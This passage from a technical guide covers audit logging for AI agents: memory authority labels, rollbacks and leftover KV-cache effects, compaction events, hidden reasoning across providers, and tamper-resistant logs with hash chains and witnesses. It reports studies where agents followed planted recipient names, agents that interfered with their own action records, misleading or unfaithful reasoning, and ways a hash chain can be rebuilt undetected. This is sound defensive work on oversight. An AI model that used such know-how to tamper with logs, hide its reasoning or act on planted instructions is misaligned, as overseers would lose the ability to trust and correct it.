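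Zhan and colleagues also gave models a memory without its source and asked for a task that depended on it. The models took the action in 50.3% of cases where the original source didn't permit it and 49.4% of cases where it did, so they evidently couldn't tell permitted actions from unauthorised ones. Mentioning the source in the memory's text reduced the rate of unauthorised actions only to 40.5%. A separate label stating the memory's authority reduced it to 5.8%, and the models still completed the permitted tasks.

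The harness can assign these labels automatically. In a test that ran from the original conversation to the final action, with a model predicting the labels, unauthorised actions fell from 59 of 350 to none. The agent completed 140 permitted tasks with the labels and 139 without them. The test used one selected combination of models, so other systems may do worse.

The record of a merged memory should therefore include the model and instructions that produced it and how the harness chose its authority label. These are in addition to the sources, authority label and replaced entries that the common record format covers. The harness should also store the label with the memory itself, because it needs the label when it loads the memory.

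Choosing a memory's authority label is difficult when the sources differ in authority. The cautious option is to give every memory the lowest authority of any source the model read. When Zhan and colleagues tried this, unauthorised actions fell to 5.1%, but permitted actions also fell. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted text separately, or tracking the source of each claim.

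If the memory consolidation job reads a compaction summary instead of the full transcript, it can also store the summary's mistakes as facts. An auditor should be able to trace a memory back to the compaction record, and from there to the original messages.

### Record what a rollback restores

A rollback removes the abandoned turns from the prompt and may also restore files and memory, but some effects of the abandoned work can remain.

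| What the rollback should restore | What can remain | What to log |
|---|---|---|
| Files and processes | Files outside the saved area, or programs still running | Identifiers of the saved states before and after |
| Conversation | Abandoned turns in the transcript, which the harness could load again | The transcript version and the removed turns |
| Memory | Notes saved during the abandoned work | The memory version and the entries undone |
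| The server's KV cache | Results computed from the removed text | Session and cache identifiers, or a flag if the provider hides them |
| Outside systems | Sent messages and submitted forms | The effects that the harness couldn't undo |

The log must keep the abandoned turns even though the agent no longer has them. They may contain the reason for the rollback, as well as commands that changed something outside the harness's control.

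An agent's memory needs its own version history. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) adds version control to the memory of agents built with Google's Agent Development Kit. It saves a snapshot of the whole memory at every write and keeps a log of the changes. A rollback restores an earlier snapshot, and the agent can then read only that version. If each write record includes the version number, an auditor can see what was in memory at any call.

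Telling a model to ignore later information is a poor substitute for restoring its earlier memory. In one test, a Llama model answered questions about an earlier state of a long conversation. It scored 36.1% after ChronoMem restored the earlier memory, but 2.3% when it was only told to go back.

ChronoMem's rollback deletes the versions after the restored one. Auditors may need those versions because they may have influenced many calls, so the harness should copy them to its own store before rolling back. ChronoMem updates any separate search index only after restoring the memory, and the rollback can finish even if that update fails. The agent might then still find a deleted note by searching, so the harness should log whether the update succeeded.

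Users can ask ChronoMem in plain language to undo a change, but it often chooses the wrong version. It picked the right one 20.5% of the time on one set of conversations and 33.4% on another, according to the results tables (the text gives 39.4% for the second). A harness should show the user the chosen version before restoring it, and log the user's words, the version and the approval.

### The server can keep what the rollback removed

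*Aborted but Not Forgotten* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) measured how often leftover results in the KV cache change an agent's decision after a rollback.

In the experiment, an agent has to send a confidential file to an approved recipient. During some tentative work, it reads a document, tool result or user message that names a different recipient. The application rejects this work, removes it from the conversation and asks the agent to send the file. In one version, the server continues from the cache it built while the rejected text was present. In the other, it first rebuilds the cache from the remaining conversation. The final request is identical in both versions, so any difference in the recipient must come from the cache.

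The researchers tried nine variations on each of seven open-weight models, for 63 cases. The agent sent the file to the wrong recipient in 25 cases with the old cache and in none with the rebuilt cache. The request didn't include that recipient's name. With the old cache, two models failed in all nine cases, one failed in six and one failed in one. The other three always chose the approved recipient.

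Even when the rejected text only stated a recipient and contained no command, the agent used the wrong recipient in 7 of 21 cases. When Zhang and Yang replaced the name in the cache with neutral text of the same length, all 25 failures disappeared, which rules out the cache's length as the cause.

The same problem occurred with LangGraph, an agent framework that can restore an earlier state of a conversation. LangGraph restored the conversation correctly every time, but it doesn't control the server's cache, and the agent chose the wrong recipient in 25 of 45 cases. An instruction to ignore rejected work reduced the failures to 14 of 45 in a similar test.

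The problem arises only when the server continues from a saved session without checking its cache against the full current prompt, so caches that match the exact text of each request don't have it. Zhang and Yang list the hidden caches of commercial providers as unknown. The finding is therefore most relevant to teams that host their own models and keep sessions open to save time.

Such a team should log the session and cache identifiers with every rollback, along with the number of tokens in the cache. Suppose the remaining conversation has 60,000 tokens and the abandoned work had 3,000. If the next call starts from a cache of 63,000 tokens, the rollback was incomplete. A hash of the cached tokens would be a more reliable check, since two different texts can have the same length.

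Zhang and Yang found three fixes that worked in every case they tried: rebuilding the cache, cutting it back to the remaining conversation, and restoring a copy saved before the rejected work. The harness should log which fix it used. Where a commercial provider hides the cache, Shah and Kathrotia suggest resending the whole prompt without relying on server state, or changing the start of the prompt so that the server can't reuse old results.

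### Compaction events in existing protocols

Some software now reports compaction as an event. The Agent Client Protocol, which connects agents to programs such as code editors, originally had no message for it, so agents had to leave compaction out, mention it in the chat or invent their own format. benbrandt drafted a standard update for reporting it in July 2026 and had prepared it for the protocol's stable version by 6 October, subject to approval by the core team.

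Each compaction has an identifier and a status: in progress, completed, failed or cancelled. The agent can include a summary, whole or in pieces, and a later update can replace or clear it. Saving only the final state could therefore lose an earlier version of the summary, so a program should log every update as it arrives.

The update's summary is optional, and because it is for users, it excludes internal framing and hidden instructions. An instruction that the harness puts around the summary can therefore steer the agent's next call without appearing in the update. The update also has no standard fields for the old history or the rules that the summary dropped. The update is most useful for checking that the harness's own log includes every compaction.

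The updates may be incomplete even for that purpose. Version 1 of the protocol allows an agent to send them only to a program that declares support. An early release of the Claude adapter could also leave an interrupted compaction marked as in progress, but a later release fixed this.

Cloudflare's *Diagnostics channels* describes a compaction event for Think, part of the company's agent software. The event records whether compaction was triggered because the prompt was about to overflow or because it already had, and whether compaction shortened the history. It doesn't include the old text or the summary. Developers can replace or switch off the code that emits these events.

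A second event records transcript repairs. Before Think sends a saved conversation to the model provider, it may remove tool calls left without a result and correct malformed tool inputs. The event includes the number of repairs and can include the identifiers of the tool calls, but not the text before or after the repair.

A repair can hide from the agent a change it has already made. If the command at call 44 had changed the billing table and then crashed before returning a result, a repair could have removed the command from the history, and the agent might have run it again. The harness should therefore save the transcript before any repair and link the saved copy to the request that follows.

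## Record what can be seen of the agent's reasoning

The records so far can establish that the billing rule was missing from the prompt at call 44 of the 60-call session. They can't establish why the agent decided to change the billing table. Investigators usually look for that in the agent's "reasoning", a word people use for three different things:

- *Written plans* are to-do lists and outlines that the agent writes down and revises. They are ordinary text, so the harness can log all of it.
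- *Reasoning text* is what the model generates before an answer or a tool call. The harness may get the full text, a summary, an encrypted copy or only a token count, depending on the provider.
- *Internal computation* is the arithmetic that turns the prompt into the next token. A harness that calls a commercial model receives none of it. A team that hosts its own model can save some of the intermediate values, but nobody can yet read them as a full list of reasons.

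Plans and reasoning text belong in a record of self-modification because both can stay in the prompt and steer later calls.

### Save every version of the plan

*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) uses a log format that puts plans, reasoning and reflections in one category, apart from the agent's actions and the data it exchanges with outside systems. It makes sense for an auditor to separate the plans from the reasoning and reflections, because only the plans are always readable.

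If the agent revises its plan with a planning tool, as in Codex, a tool log with content turned on already contains the new wording. But the agent may rewrite the whole list to change one line, so the harness should save each revision as a numbered version and compare it with the last one, step by step. For the 60-call session, a revision just before the breach might look like this:

```
PLAN P4   call 43   14:30:12
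  follows     P3 (call 31, from compaction C1)
  writer      main model
  added       "add a currency column to the billing table"
  removed     none
  completed   "fix rounding in checkout totals"
  observed    tool result 42-1: no column "currency"
  link        same column name in both texts
  since P3    24 new segments, list 8d55
```

The `observed` field identifies the last thing the agent read before it revised the plan. The `link` field gives the evidence connecting that observation to the revision, which here is a shared column name. Often the only evidence is that one came before the other, and the entry should then read "order only". The cause may also be something earlier, so the record lists everything that entered the prompt since the previous version. Twelve calls, each with a command and its output, make 24 segments.

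P3 exists even though the agent made no planning call at call 31, because a compaction summary usually includes the next steps and so replaces the old plan. If P2 had included the step "ask the developer before touching billing" and P3 had not, comparing the two short lists would reveal the loss.

A step that disappears before the agent has finished it deserves more attention than one that changes from "pending" to "done". The harness can also check steps marked "done" against the tool log. After the edit at call 12, for example, the agent might mark "run all the tests" as done when no command ran the slow tests.

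An unchanged to-do list doesn't show that the agent kept to its earlier plan. Agents sometimes do things that aren't in their plans, and they sometimes plan in a file or an ordinary message. A record of file writes will include a plan in a file, but a plan in a message is harder to recognise.

### What providers return

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold the raw reasoning text of their commercial models. OpenAI returns a summary if the developer asks for one. If OpenAI's server doesn't store the response, each reasoning item also includes an encrypted copy of the reasoning that the harness can send back with later requests.

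According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, every block of reasoning has a `signature` field that contains an encrypted copy of the full text. The readable field is empty by default on recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna says he looked for the reasoning in a Claude Code session log and found only a 600-character signature. Developers can request a summary, but a different model writes it. Asking the agent to explain its reasoning in the answer isn't a reliable alternative, because on several recent models Anthropic may refuse such a request as an attempt to extract the reasoning.

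Some Claude models also write progress updates, which are short notes between tool calls about what the model just found and what it will do next. These help connect an observation to a plan, but the model writes them for the person watching. If the developer requests only the updates, any readable text is an update, but if the developer requests summaries of everything, the harness can't distinguish updates from summaries of reasoning. The models also write fewer updates in long chains of tool calls, where an auditor would want them most.

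Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement for Gemini 2.5 and 3 models. In the Interactions API, each reasoning step has an encrypted signature and an optional summary, which can be empty. The version of *Gemini thinking* for the generateContent interface adds that Gemini 2.5 models return signatures only when thinking is on and the request declares functions the model can call.

Open-weight models can expose more of their reasoning. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that these models give developers the raw reasoning for analysis and safety research, but advises against showing it to end users because it may include harmful content or reveal private instructions. The models can also make tool calls within their reasoning, so a harness that discards the reasoning may lose part of the record of the agent's actions.

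| Models | Readable reasoning | Encrypted copy | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, commercial | Summary, on request | When the server doesn't store the response | Included in output tokens |
| Anthropic | Summary; off by default on recent models | In every block | Included in output tokens |
| Google, Interactions API | Summary, on request | In every reasoning step | Separate from output tokens |
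| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Full text | Not needed | The team can count them |

### When earlier reasoning leaves the prompt

An encrypted reasoning item is a segment of the prompt, so dropping it changes the text that steers the agent, even though nobody on the customer's side can read what was lost. In the 60-call session, the model may have restated the billing rule in its reasoning several times before call 31. A compaction that sends only a summary removes those copies too, and no check on names or rules can detect the loss.

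Reasoning items can also be dropped at the end of a turn, which runs from a user's message to the agent's final reply and includes every tool call in between. All 60 calls belong to one turn. If the developer then sends a second request, older Claude models drop the reasoning from the first, as do OpenAI models from before GPT-5.6 by default. GPT-5.6 keeps it by default, as do Claude Opus from version 4.5 and Claude Sonnet from version 4.6. The same harness could therefore send the same history to two models and get different effective prompts. OpenAI reports the rule it applied in the response's `reasoning.context` field, so the harness should log that field at every call.

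Editing earlier text can also remove reasoning. The check on Claude Fable 5.1 that rejects or drops reasoning after an edit now covers more models. According to Anthropic, it applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, but only to newer accounts on Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, as on Fable 5.1. Users could get Claude to print the contents of an encrypted reasoning block by editing the text before it, so Anthropic added the check to stop people from training other models on that reasoning.

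OpenAI has a comparable check from GPT-6.2 onward, but it treats deletions differently. Suppose a harness deletes only the developer's first message, which contains the billing rule. Anthropic counts the deletion as a mismatch, so the later reasoning fails the check. OpenAI removes reasoning if someone inserts or edits earlier content, but not if they only delete a whole item, so an auditor who relied on OpenAI's check to detect changes would miss the deletion.

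Switching models can hide earlier reasoning for a single call. Claude Opus 5.5 can't read Claude Fable 5.1's reasoning. If the harness falls back from Fable to Opus at call 35, the request may still contain all the old reasoning blocks, but Opus works without them. When the harness returns to Fable at call 36, Fable can read them again. The log therefore needs to record each item's status at every call, because a single "removed" entry would be wrong one call later.

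OpenAI and Anthropic can both list removed items and the reasons for removal in a response field called `input_transformations`. Anthropic includes the field only if the request has a particular beta header. If the harness switches thinking on or off partway through a turn, Anthropic doesn't return an error, but it disables thinking for that request and may strip earlier blocks. The harness can detect this by checking whether the response contains any reasoning blocks.

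Google's *Thought signatures* requires a harness that manages its own history to send back every reasoning step unchanged, even at the lowest thinking level. When the harness switches models, Google's backend handles compatibility, so the log should mark the older steps as "unknown" unless the response reports what happened to them.

### Log reasoning that nobody can read

The harness can still record that a hidden item existed, how long it was and when it left. For the reasoning before the edit at call 12, the entry might be:

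```
REASONING R12   call 12
  place      messages.23.content.0
  hash       b7e2 (encrypted copy)
  summary    not requested
  tokens     1,240
  effort     medium
  in prompt  calls 13-30
  left       call 31, compaction C1
```

The hash should cover the encrypted copy, because that is what the server decrypts for the model. The summary is only for people to read. If someone types new words into the empty text field of a Claude reasoning block and sends it back, Anthropic ignores them.

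Google's generateContent puts signatures inside other parts of the response, such as a function call, so the harness should hash each signature separately from that part's readable text.

Google leaves reasoning tokens out of its output count, while OpenAI and Anthropic include them, so token counts need converting before anyone compares providers. Google gives an example of a response with 171 output tokens and 297 reasoning tokens, which OpenAI and Anthropic would count as 468 output tokens. Both also report the number of reasoning tokens separately, and *Extended thinking* describes Anthropic's field for it. The April 2026 copy of OpenTelemetry's conventions lists a field for a model call's output tokens but none for its reasoning tokens, so a team that follows the conventions has to add its own.

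The count also helps to interpret an empty summary. If the summary is empty but the count is 8,000, the model did reason. The summary may be empty because the developer didn't request one, because the request needed little reasoning, or because of a fault. In an OpenAI forum thread, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a respondent reproduced empty summaries on three GPT-5 models with one setting. A call can also run out of tokens while the model is still reasoning and return no visible text.

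The effort setting controls how much a model reasons. OpenAI lets a harness raise or lower it mid-conversation by adding an update to the history, but the response still reports the original setting. If the harness raises the setting from "low" to "high" and copies the value from the response, it will log "low", so it should log the update instead.

Anthropic warns that encrypted items can contain private information that isn't visible in a transcript, so a tool that searches logs for passwords or names can't remove it. On four recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Sonnet 5.5, only the account that created the reasoning, or one linked to it, can use it. If an outside investigator replays a saved session from an unlinked account, the model won't have the earlier reasoning.

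### Stated reasons and actual causes

A team that runs gpt-oss can log all of the model's reasoning text and still miss some causes of its answer. The reasoning text is an output of the model's internal computation, and text in the prompt can influence the answer without the model writing about it. Influence may also come from outside the prompt, as with the KV cache results left over after a rollback.

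*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) measures how often a model's reasoning mentions something that influenced its answer. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, so they checked whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

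I wouldn't apply the 25% figure to a current agent. Both models are old, and a model can easily use a short hint without writing about it. An agent that alters a database over several calls has more to work out, so it may be more likely to leave some trace in the text. But there is no reason to assume that newer models are easier to read. OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable.

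The usual reply is that incomplete evidence is still evidence, and some arithmetic supports it. Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that a README did or did not influence a change of plan. If it did, assume the reasoning mentions it 25% of the time. If it didn't, assume the reasoning wrongly credits it 1% of the time. Then:

P(influence, given a mention) = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.01) = 96%

P(influence, given no mention) = 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.99) = 43%

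A mention in the agent's reasoning is very strong evidence of where a change came from, but the absence of one barely changes the probability. The strength of a mention depends on my assumption that the agent credits the wrong source 1% of the time. If it did so 10% of the time, a mention would raise the probability to only 71%. Zhang, Yang and Xu note that a compromised agent may deliberately record misleading reasoning, so the 10% rate may be safer to use in a security investigation. Summaries of the reasoning weaken the evidence further, because the model that writes them can leave out a mention that was in the original.

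Reasoning text is also useful as one input among several. Zhang and colleagues gave a model an agent's reasoning, actions and outside data, and asked it to judge each action. The model detected 81.5% of 81 unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 11.8% of 68 safe ones. It used all the records together, so we can't tell from these results how much the reasoning contributed.

### When a plan changes for no recorded reason

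Suppose plan P4 had added the billing step with no test failure before it, and the available reasoning didn't mention the step. The log would still show that the model made the change, because it contains the tool call and the new text, but it wouldn't show why. This wouldn't be an unexplained change in the sense used for prompts, because the writer is known.

The auditor can infer that the plan changed between two known calls and that no recorded input is obviously connected to the new step. The cause could be something the agent read much earlier, a rule no longer in the prompt, reasoning the provider withheld, an edit on the provider's server, or an input the harness failed to log. A model's output is also partly random, so the same prompt can produce a different plan on another run.

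The auditor can't infer that the agent had a hidden motive or came up with the step unprompted. I would write "reason not recorded" in the log and then look for missing inputs, starting by comparing expected and billed tokens for the calls since P3.

Rerunning the call is a better test than rereading the reasoning. Using the stored prompt for call 43, the auditor can run the call 20 times as it was and 20 times with the billing rule restored. If the billing step appears in 15 of the first set and 2 of the second, the missing rule made a large difference, regardless of what the agent wrote in its reasoning.

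On models that check for edited history, restoring the rule can also cause the model to lose its earlier reasoning, so the two sets would differ in both the rule and the reasoning. The auditor should remove the reasoning blocks from both sets to make the comparison fair, though neither set will then reproduce exactly what the model received at call 43.

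## Store the record where the agent cannot alter it

Rerunning call 43 is a fair test only if the stored prompt is the one the harness sent. If the agent can write to the log, it could have changed that prompt or removed the records of its edits.

### Keep the log out of the agent's workspace

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents keep a simple JSON log file, which a malicious skill or tool can overwrite. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes an investigation that found agents under evaluation had interfered with records of their own actions, although the investigators did not establish that any agent had changed an earlier entry.

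A log in the workspace can also be lost or reread by accident. The agent may run a cleanup command that deletes every file outside version control, including the log. If the harness rolls back the workspace, it may restore an older copy of the log and lose the entries about the abandoned work. The agent may open the log while searching the folder, which brings old text, including any planted instructions, back into the prompt.

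Operating systems protect their logs with strict file permissions, and Linux can mark a file as append-only, which lets programs add lines but not change existing ones. An administrator can remove that mark, so it doesn't stop an agent with administrator rights. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) recommends keeping append-only logs outside the agent's sandbox.

A practical arrangement has three parts:

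1. The logging code runs outside the sandbox, under an account that the agent can't use.
2. The harness sends each record to another machine immediately, through a connection that can add records but can't change or delete them. If it waits until the session ends, the whole record is at risk until then.
3. The harness fills in the identity of the agent and the session. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) points out that a log that identifies actors by the credentials they present will blame whoever the credentials name, even if another agent was using them.

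Shah and Kathrotia would keep active approvals in the same protected store, because a rollback that restores an old approval could let the agent use it again.

### Four levels of integrity

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) ranks logs by how well they resist tampering. The last column of the table adds the gaps that remain at each level.

| Level | Protection | What can still go wrong |
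|---|---|---|
| 0, none | Nothing checks the entries | Anyone who can write to the log can change it unnoticed |
| 1, append-only | The store refuses to delete or reorder entries | Whoever administers the store may be able to lift the restriction |
| 2, hash-chained | Each entry includes the hash of the one before it | Someone can change an entry and recompute every later hash |
| 3, signed | A private key signs entries or batches, and outsiders can check the signatures | Whoever holds the key can sign a false log |

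The ranking doesn't account for where the log is stored. A hash-chained file in the agent's workspace ranks above an append-only log on another machine, even though the agent could rebuild the file and can't reach the log. The levels are most useful for comparing logs that are equally hard for the agent to reach. Similarly, the signing key adds little protection if it is stored on the agent's machine.

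Teams also can't add protection afterwards. A signature added on Friday certifies what the log contained that day but, as Nian and colleagues note, not that nobody had changed it before then.

### A three-entry hash chain

*halo-record*, an open-source Python package that logs agents' actions, computes each entry's hash from all of the entry's other fields, including the previous entry's hash. It first puts these fields into a standard order and format, so that the same data always produces the same text, and then computes the SHA-256 hash of that text. The first entry uses 64 zeros as its previous hash.

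Here are three entries from the 60-call session, with invented hashes of four characters:

```
1  prev 0000  call 12: agent edits instruction file         hash 6d1b
2  prev 6d1b  call 31: compaction, billing rule dropped     hash e582
3  prev e582  call 44: command changes billing table        hash 40fa
```

Suppose someone who maintains the harness wants to blame the model for the breach and changes "dropped" to "kept" in entry 2. A verifier recomputes the hash of the edited entry and gets `1c97`, which doesn't match the stored `e582`.

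The editor could replace the stored hash with `1c97`. Entry 2 would then pass, but entry 3 would still give `e582` as the previous hash. Correcting that changes the contents of entry 3, so its own hash has to change too:

```
1  prev 0000  call 12: agent edits instruction file         hash 6d1b
2  prev 6d1b  call 31: compaction, billing rule kept        hash 1c97
3  prev 1c97  call 44: command changes billing table        hash b3d0
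```

Every link is now correct. The last hash is `b3d0` instead of `40fa`, but only someone with a copy of the old hash could tell that it changed. The editor needs no secret to do this, and a computer can rebuild a chain of thousands of entries in well under a second. Editing only the last entry is even easier, because no later entry contains its hash.

Chains can also raise false alarms. The developer of *waxseal*, another logging package, describes a production system that added fields to the hashed part of each entry without recording which format each entry used. The verifier then applied the new format to old entries, and they all failed. Each entry should therefore include its format version.

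### Missing entries and rebuilt chains

A chain protects only the entries that the harness writes. If the harness had no logging code for compaction, the log would go from call 12 to call 44 with correct links, and the verifier would accept it.

Sequence numbers catch some of these gaps. The harness should assign each event a number when the event begins, before writing its record. If the record of event 2 is lost before it reaches the store, the jump from 1 to 3 shows that a record is missing. Long operations such as compaction should have separate start and end entries, so that a start without an end reveals a crash or a lost record. Nian and colleagues observe that without such markers, an auditor may be unable to tell whether a phase never happened or wasn't recorded. Sequence numbers can't reveal an event that bypasses the logging code, because that event never gets a number.

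To detect a rebuilt chain, the team needs an outside *witness*, a party that periodically saves the number of entries and the latest hash. After call 44, the witness would save the count 3 and the hash `40fa`. The rebuilt chain also has three entries, but its latest hash is `b3d0`, which doesn't match the saved one. If someone deleted the last entry instead, the count would drop to 2. The witness for halo-record receives only these two values, so the contents of the log stay with the team.

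The choice of witness depends on who has to be convinced. A company that runs its own witness can reassure itself but not its customers. Brian Kuan, who wrote halo-record, plans to fund it by selling a hosted witness service, according to Help Net Security's *Halo-record*. He therefore has a commercial reason to stress this point, although the reasoning doesn't depend on his service.

A witness can reveal that entries disappeared or changed after it saved a fingerprint. It can't reveal an event that the recorder never wrote, because that event isn't in the count, so the halo-record documentation goes too far in presenting the witness as a way to prove that the log is complete. A witness also can't detect a change made to an entry before the first fingerprint that covers it. If the witness saves fingerprints at 14:20 and 14:30, someone could alter the compaction record from 14:21 undetected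 at any time before 14:30.

The model provider's usage records can reveal calls missing from the log, because the provider counts calls for its own billing. Suppose a session's log contains 60 calls but the usage records list 63. Either the log is missing three calls, or the harness logged a request and its retries as one call, or another program used the same API key. A team can rule out most innocent explanations by giving each agent its own key, logging each retry separately, and comparing periods that begin and end when the agent is idle. The log can also contain more calls than the usage records if the provider doesn't bill for failed requests.

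A matching count shows only that the log has the right number of model calls. The provider's usage records don't include edits to files on the customer's machine, so they can't reveal a missing write record. Someone could also have replaced the prompt stored for a call without changing the number of calls. The auditor can check for this by comparing the stored prompt's token count with the number billed, though a replacement with the same token count would pass.

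### Agent Flight Recorder and halo-record

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combine a chain with a public witness. Their recorder makes one event for each agent action, with eight parts:

- the action that the model proposed
- the policy checks and their results
- any human approval
- what actually ran
- what changed
- the sources and environment behind the action
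- the versions of the code involved
- any agent that delegated the task

The full text goes into a separate, encrypted store, and the chain contains its hash. In the main configuration, after every 100 events, the recorder combines their hashes in pairs until one remains, a structure called a *Merkle tree*. An auditor can then check a single event against the final hash using seven other hashes, without the other 99 events. The recorder links each final hash to the previous batch's and publishes the result on a blockchain, where anyone can read it and the operator can't quietly change it.

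The table gives the median time and storage per event in tests with 10,000 synthetic events.

| Configuration | Time per event | Storage per event |
|---|---|---|
| Plain JSON log | 20.3 microseconds | 272 bytes |
| Structured events | 6.0 microseconds | 476 bytes |
| With a hash chain | 48.2 microseconds | 477 bytes |
| Full system | 47.6 microseconds | 512 bytes |

The 48 microseconds is the total time per event, including the 20 that the plain log takes, although the paper's summary describes it as an addition. The structured fields account for most of the extra storage, and hashing for most of the extra time. About one event in a hundred takes around 30 milliseconds because it completes a batch, which the recorder then signs. If the 60-call session produced 200 events, the full system would store about 100 KB and take about 70 milliseconds, 60 of them for the two events that complete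 a batch. A production system could do the signing in the background.

Publishing the hashes costs an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computation on a test network but assumed the prices. Larger batches cost less but leave a longer stretch of recent events without a published hash, up to 100 seconds for a batch of 100 at one event per second.

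Few teams will need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage enough for an internal audit. They recommend publishing to a blockchain when two organisations are in dispute and never agreed on a neutral third party.

halo-record is simpler to adopt, since one line of Python around the agent starts the logging. Its documentation gives no latency or storage measurements. It never stores raw arguments, only a hash and a summary from which it has removed anything that matches common patterns for secrets and personal data. This protects privacy, but an auditor who needs the exact wording of the edit at call 12 would have to get it from somewhere else.

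Neither recorder is designed around changes to the prompt. Shah and Kathrotia point out that Agent Flight Recorder centres on tool calls and, as described, doesn't record compaction or merged memories. halo-record connects to Claude Code through an event that fires after a tool call, so compaction doesn't trigger it. A team could keep either system's chain and witness and add new entry types for writes, loads and compactions.

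Nian and colleagues report a median overhead of 8.3 milliseconds for Aegis, a system that checks tool calls before they run and signs a record of each. This is far higher than 48 microseconds because it includes a network request and a scan of the call's arguments, so it is a poor measure of how long signing takes.

### When the log is missing

Kuan told Help Net Security that investigators could retrieve only some of the attacking agent's logs after the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. Nian and colleagues tested whether an auditor can recover some information when a log is gone.

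One method hides a statistical signal in each agent's text by slightly changing how the model chooses its words. Each agent has its own secret key, and an auditor with the keys can later search the text for the signals. In groups of four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of the tokens to the right agent and recovered much of the order in which the agents had contributed to the final text.

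The method did much worse in a harder test that removed every agent identifier. It attributed 21% to 24% correctly, compared with 0% to 4% for the alternatives. If the measure were simple accuracy, random guessing among four to six agents would score 17% to 25%. The alternatives scored well below that, which suggests the measure was stricter, but most attributions still failed.

This method wouldn't be much use for the edit at call 12. Four words are too few for a reliable statistical signal, and a team that uses a commercial model usually can't control how the model chooses words. It also can't recover information about approvals, policy checks or text that no longer exists. The researchers built the tool they tested, and they don't present it as a substitute for a log.

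### The harness and the operator

All these designs depend on the harness recording events accurately. If a bug makes it write "billing rule kept" when the summary dropped the rule, the chain will preserve the mistake. The table lists what a team can do about different failures.

| Failure | Protection | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to edit the log | A separate store that the agent can't reach | The agent can act through an unlogged route or flood the log with events |
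| An attacker takes over the harness | Copies and fingerprints that left the machine earlier | The attacker can falsify every later entry |
| The operator rewrites the store | A witness outside the operator's control | The operator can leave events out or delay sending fingerprints |
| The harness has a bug | Test changes and independent counts | Errors that no test covers |

Shah and Kathrotia say their design can't handle a compromised harness or an operator who can rewrite the store. Bindschaedler and colleagues use published hashes to handle such an operator, but they can't guarantee that anything written after an attacker takes over the machine is true.

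One proposal is to run the part of the harness that handles tool calls in a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a processor that can prove to outsiders which code it is running. An outsider could then check that the operator hadn't replaced the logging code with a version that skips events. This is future work, and the check would not catch a bug in the approved version.

A team that investigates its own agents can usually trust the operator, because the team is the operator. That trust is much less justified if a vendor supplies the log to a customer who suspects the vendor's agent of causing damage.

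### Access and deletion requests

The log can be open to more people than the text it refers to. Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing fixed identifiers, such as the hashes of rules, as keyed hashes, and keeping the full text in an encrypted store with its own access rules. Outsiders can still verify the chain without a key, because they need only the log entries, which include the keyed hashes.

Agent Flight Recorder gives each event its own encryption key, so an auditor who needs three events out of a thousand can receive three keys and read only those events. But a court that obtains the key for a whole batch can derive the key for every event in it.

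Deleting an entry is harder because it breaks a hash chain. European data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, with exceptions that include legal obligations and legal claims. The usual solution is to keep personal text out of the chain, encrypt it separately, and destroy the key when someone makes a valid request, so that nobody can read the text but the chain can still be verified.

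In Agent Flight Recorder, deleting only an event's key achieves nothing, because software can recompute it from the batch key. By the paper's formulas, software can also recompute the batch key from a master secret. A separate random key for each piece of text would make it easier to delete one message. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that destroying keys always satisfies the law, since that depends on the country and on what the remaining records reveal.

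The compaction record for call 31 of the 60-call session quotes the billing rule. The quote makes the record easy to read, but it also puts the developer's words into the chain, which is a problem if the log has to allow deletion. In that case, the record should contain only the label R1, and the encrypted store should hold the wording. The summary and the agent's plans may repeat the same words, so the team has to search those too.

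Each deletion needs its own log entry with the date, the reason and the affected items, so that auditors don't mistake it for tampering. After the developer's message is deleted, an auditor could still tell that compaction dropped a user rule at call 31, but not what the rule was.

### How long to keep the records

A team has to keep the source of a memory for as long as the memory exists, which can be years. The team should also keep the small records of changes longer than the full prompts.

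The model provider's copies can't replace the team's own record, because how long the provider keeps them depends on the product and the contract. The team should check the current retention period when it sets up the agent.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logs for *high-risk* AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. An agent that fixes a shop's checkout code would not normally count as high-risk. The Act's "provider" is the company that puts a system on the market, which may not be the company that supplies the model, and its "deployer" is the organisation that uses the system.

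| Article | Who it applies to | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | High-risk systems | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Providers | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployers | Monitor the system, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months |

Both retention periods must also suit the system's purpose, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change them. A deployer that relied on Claude Code's 30-day default for its only copy of these logs would not keep them long enough.

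These duties don't apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The National Law Review reported the change in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 12 requires the system to record events that help identify risks or a "substantial modification", support monitoring after the system goes on sale, and let deployers monitor its operation. A substantial modification is a change that the provider didn't foresee in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or its purpose. The article doesn't mention prompts, memory or compaction.

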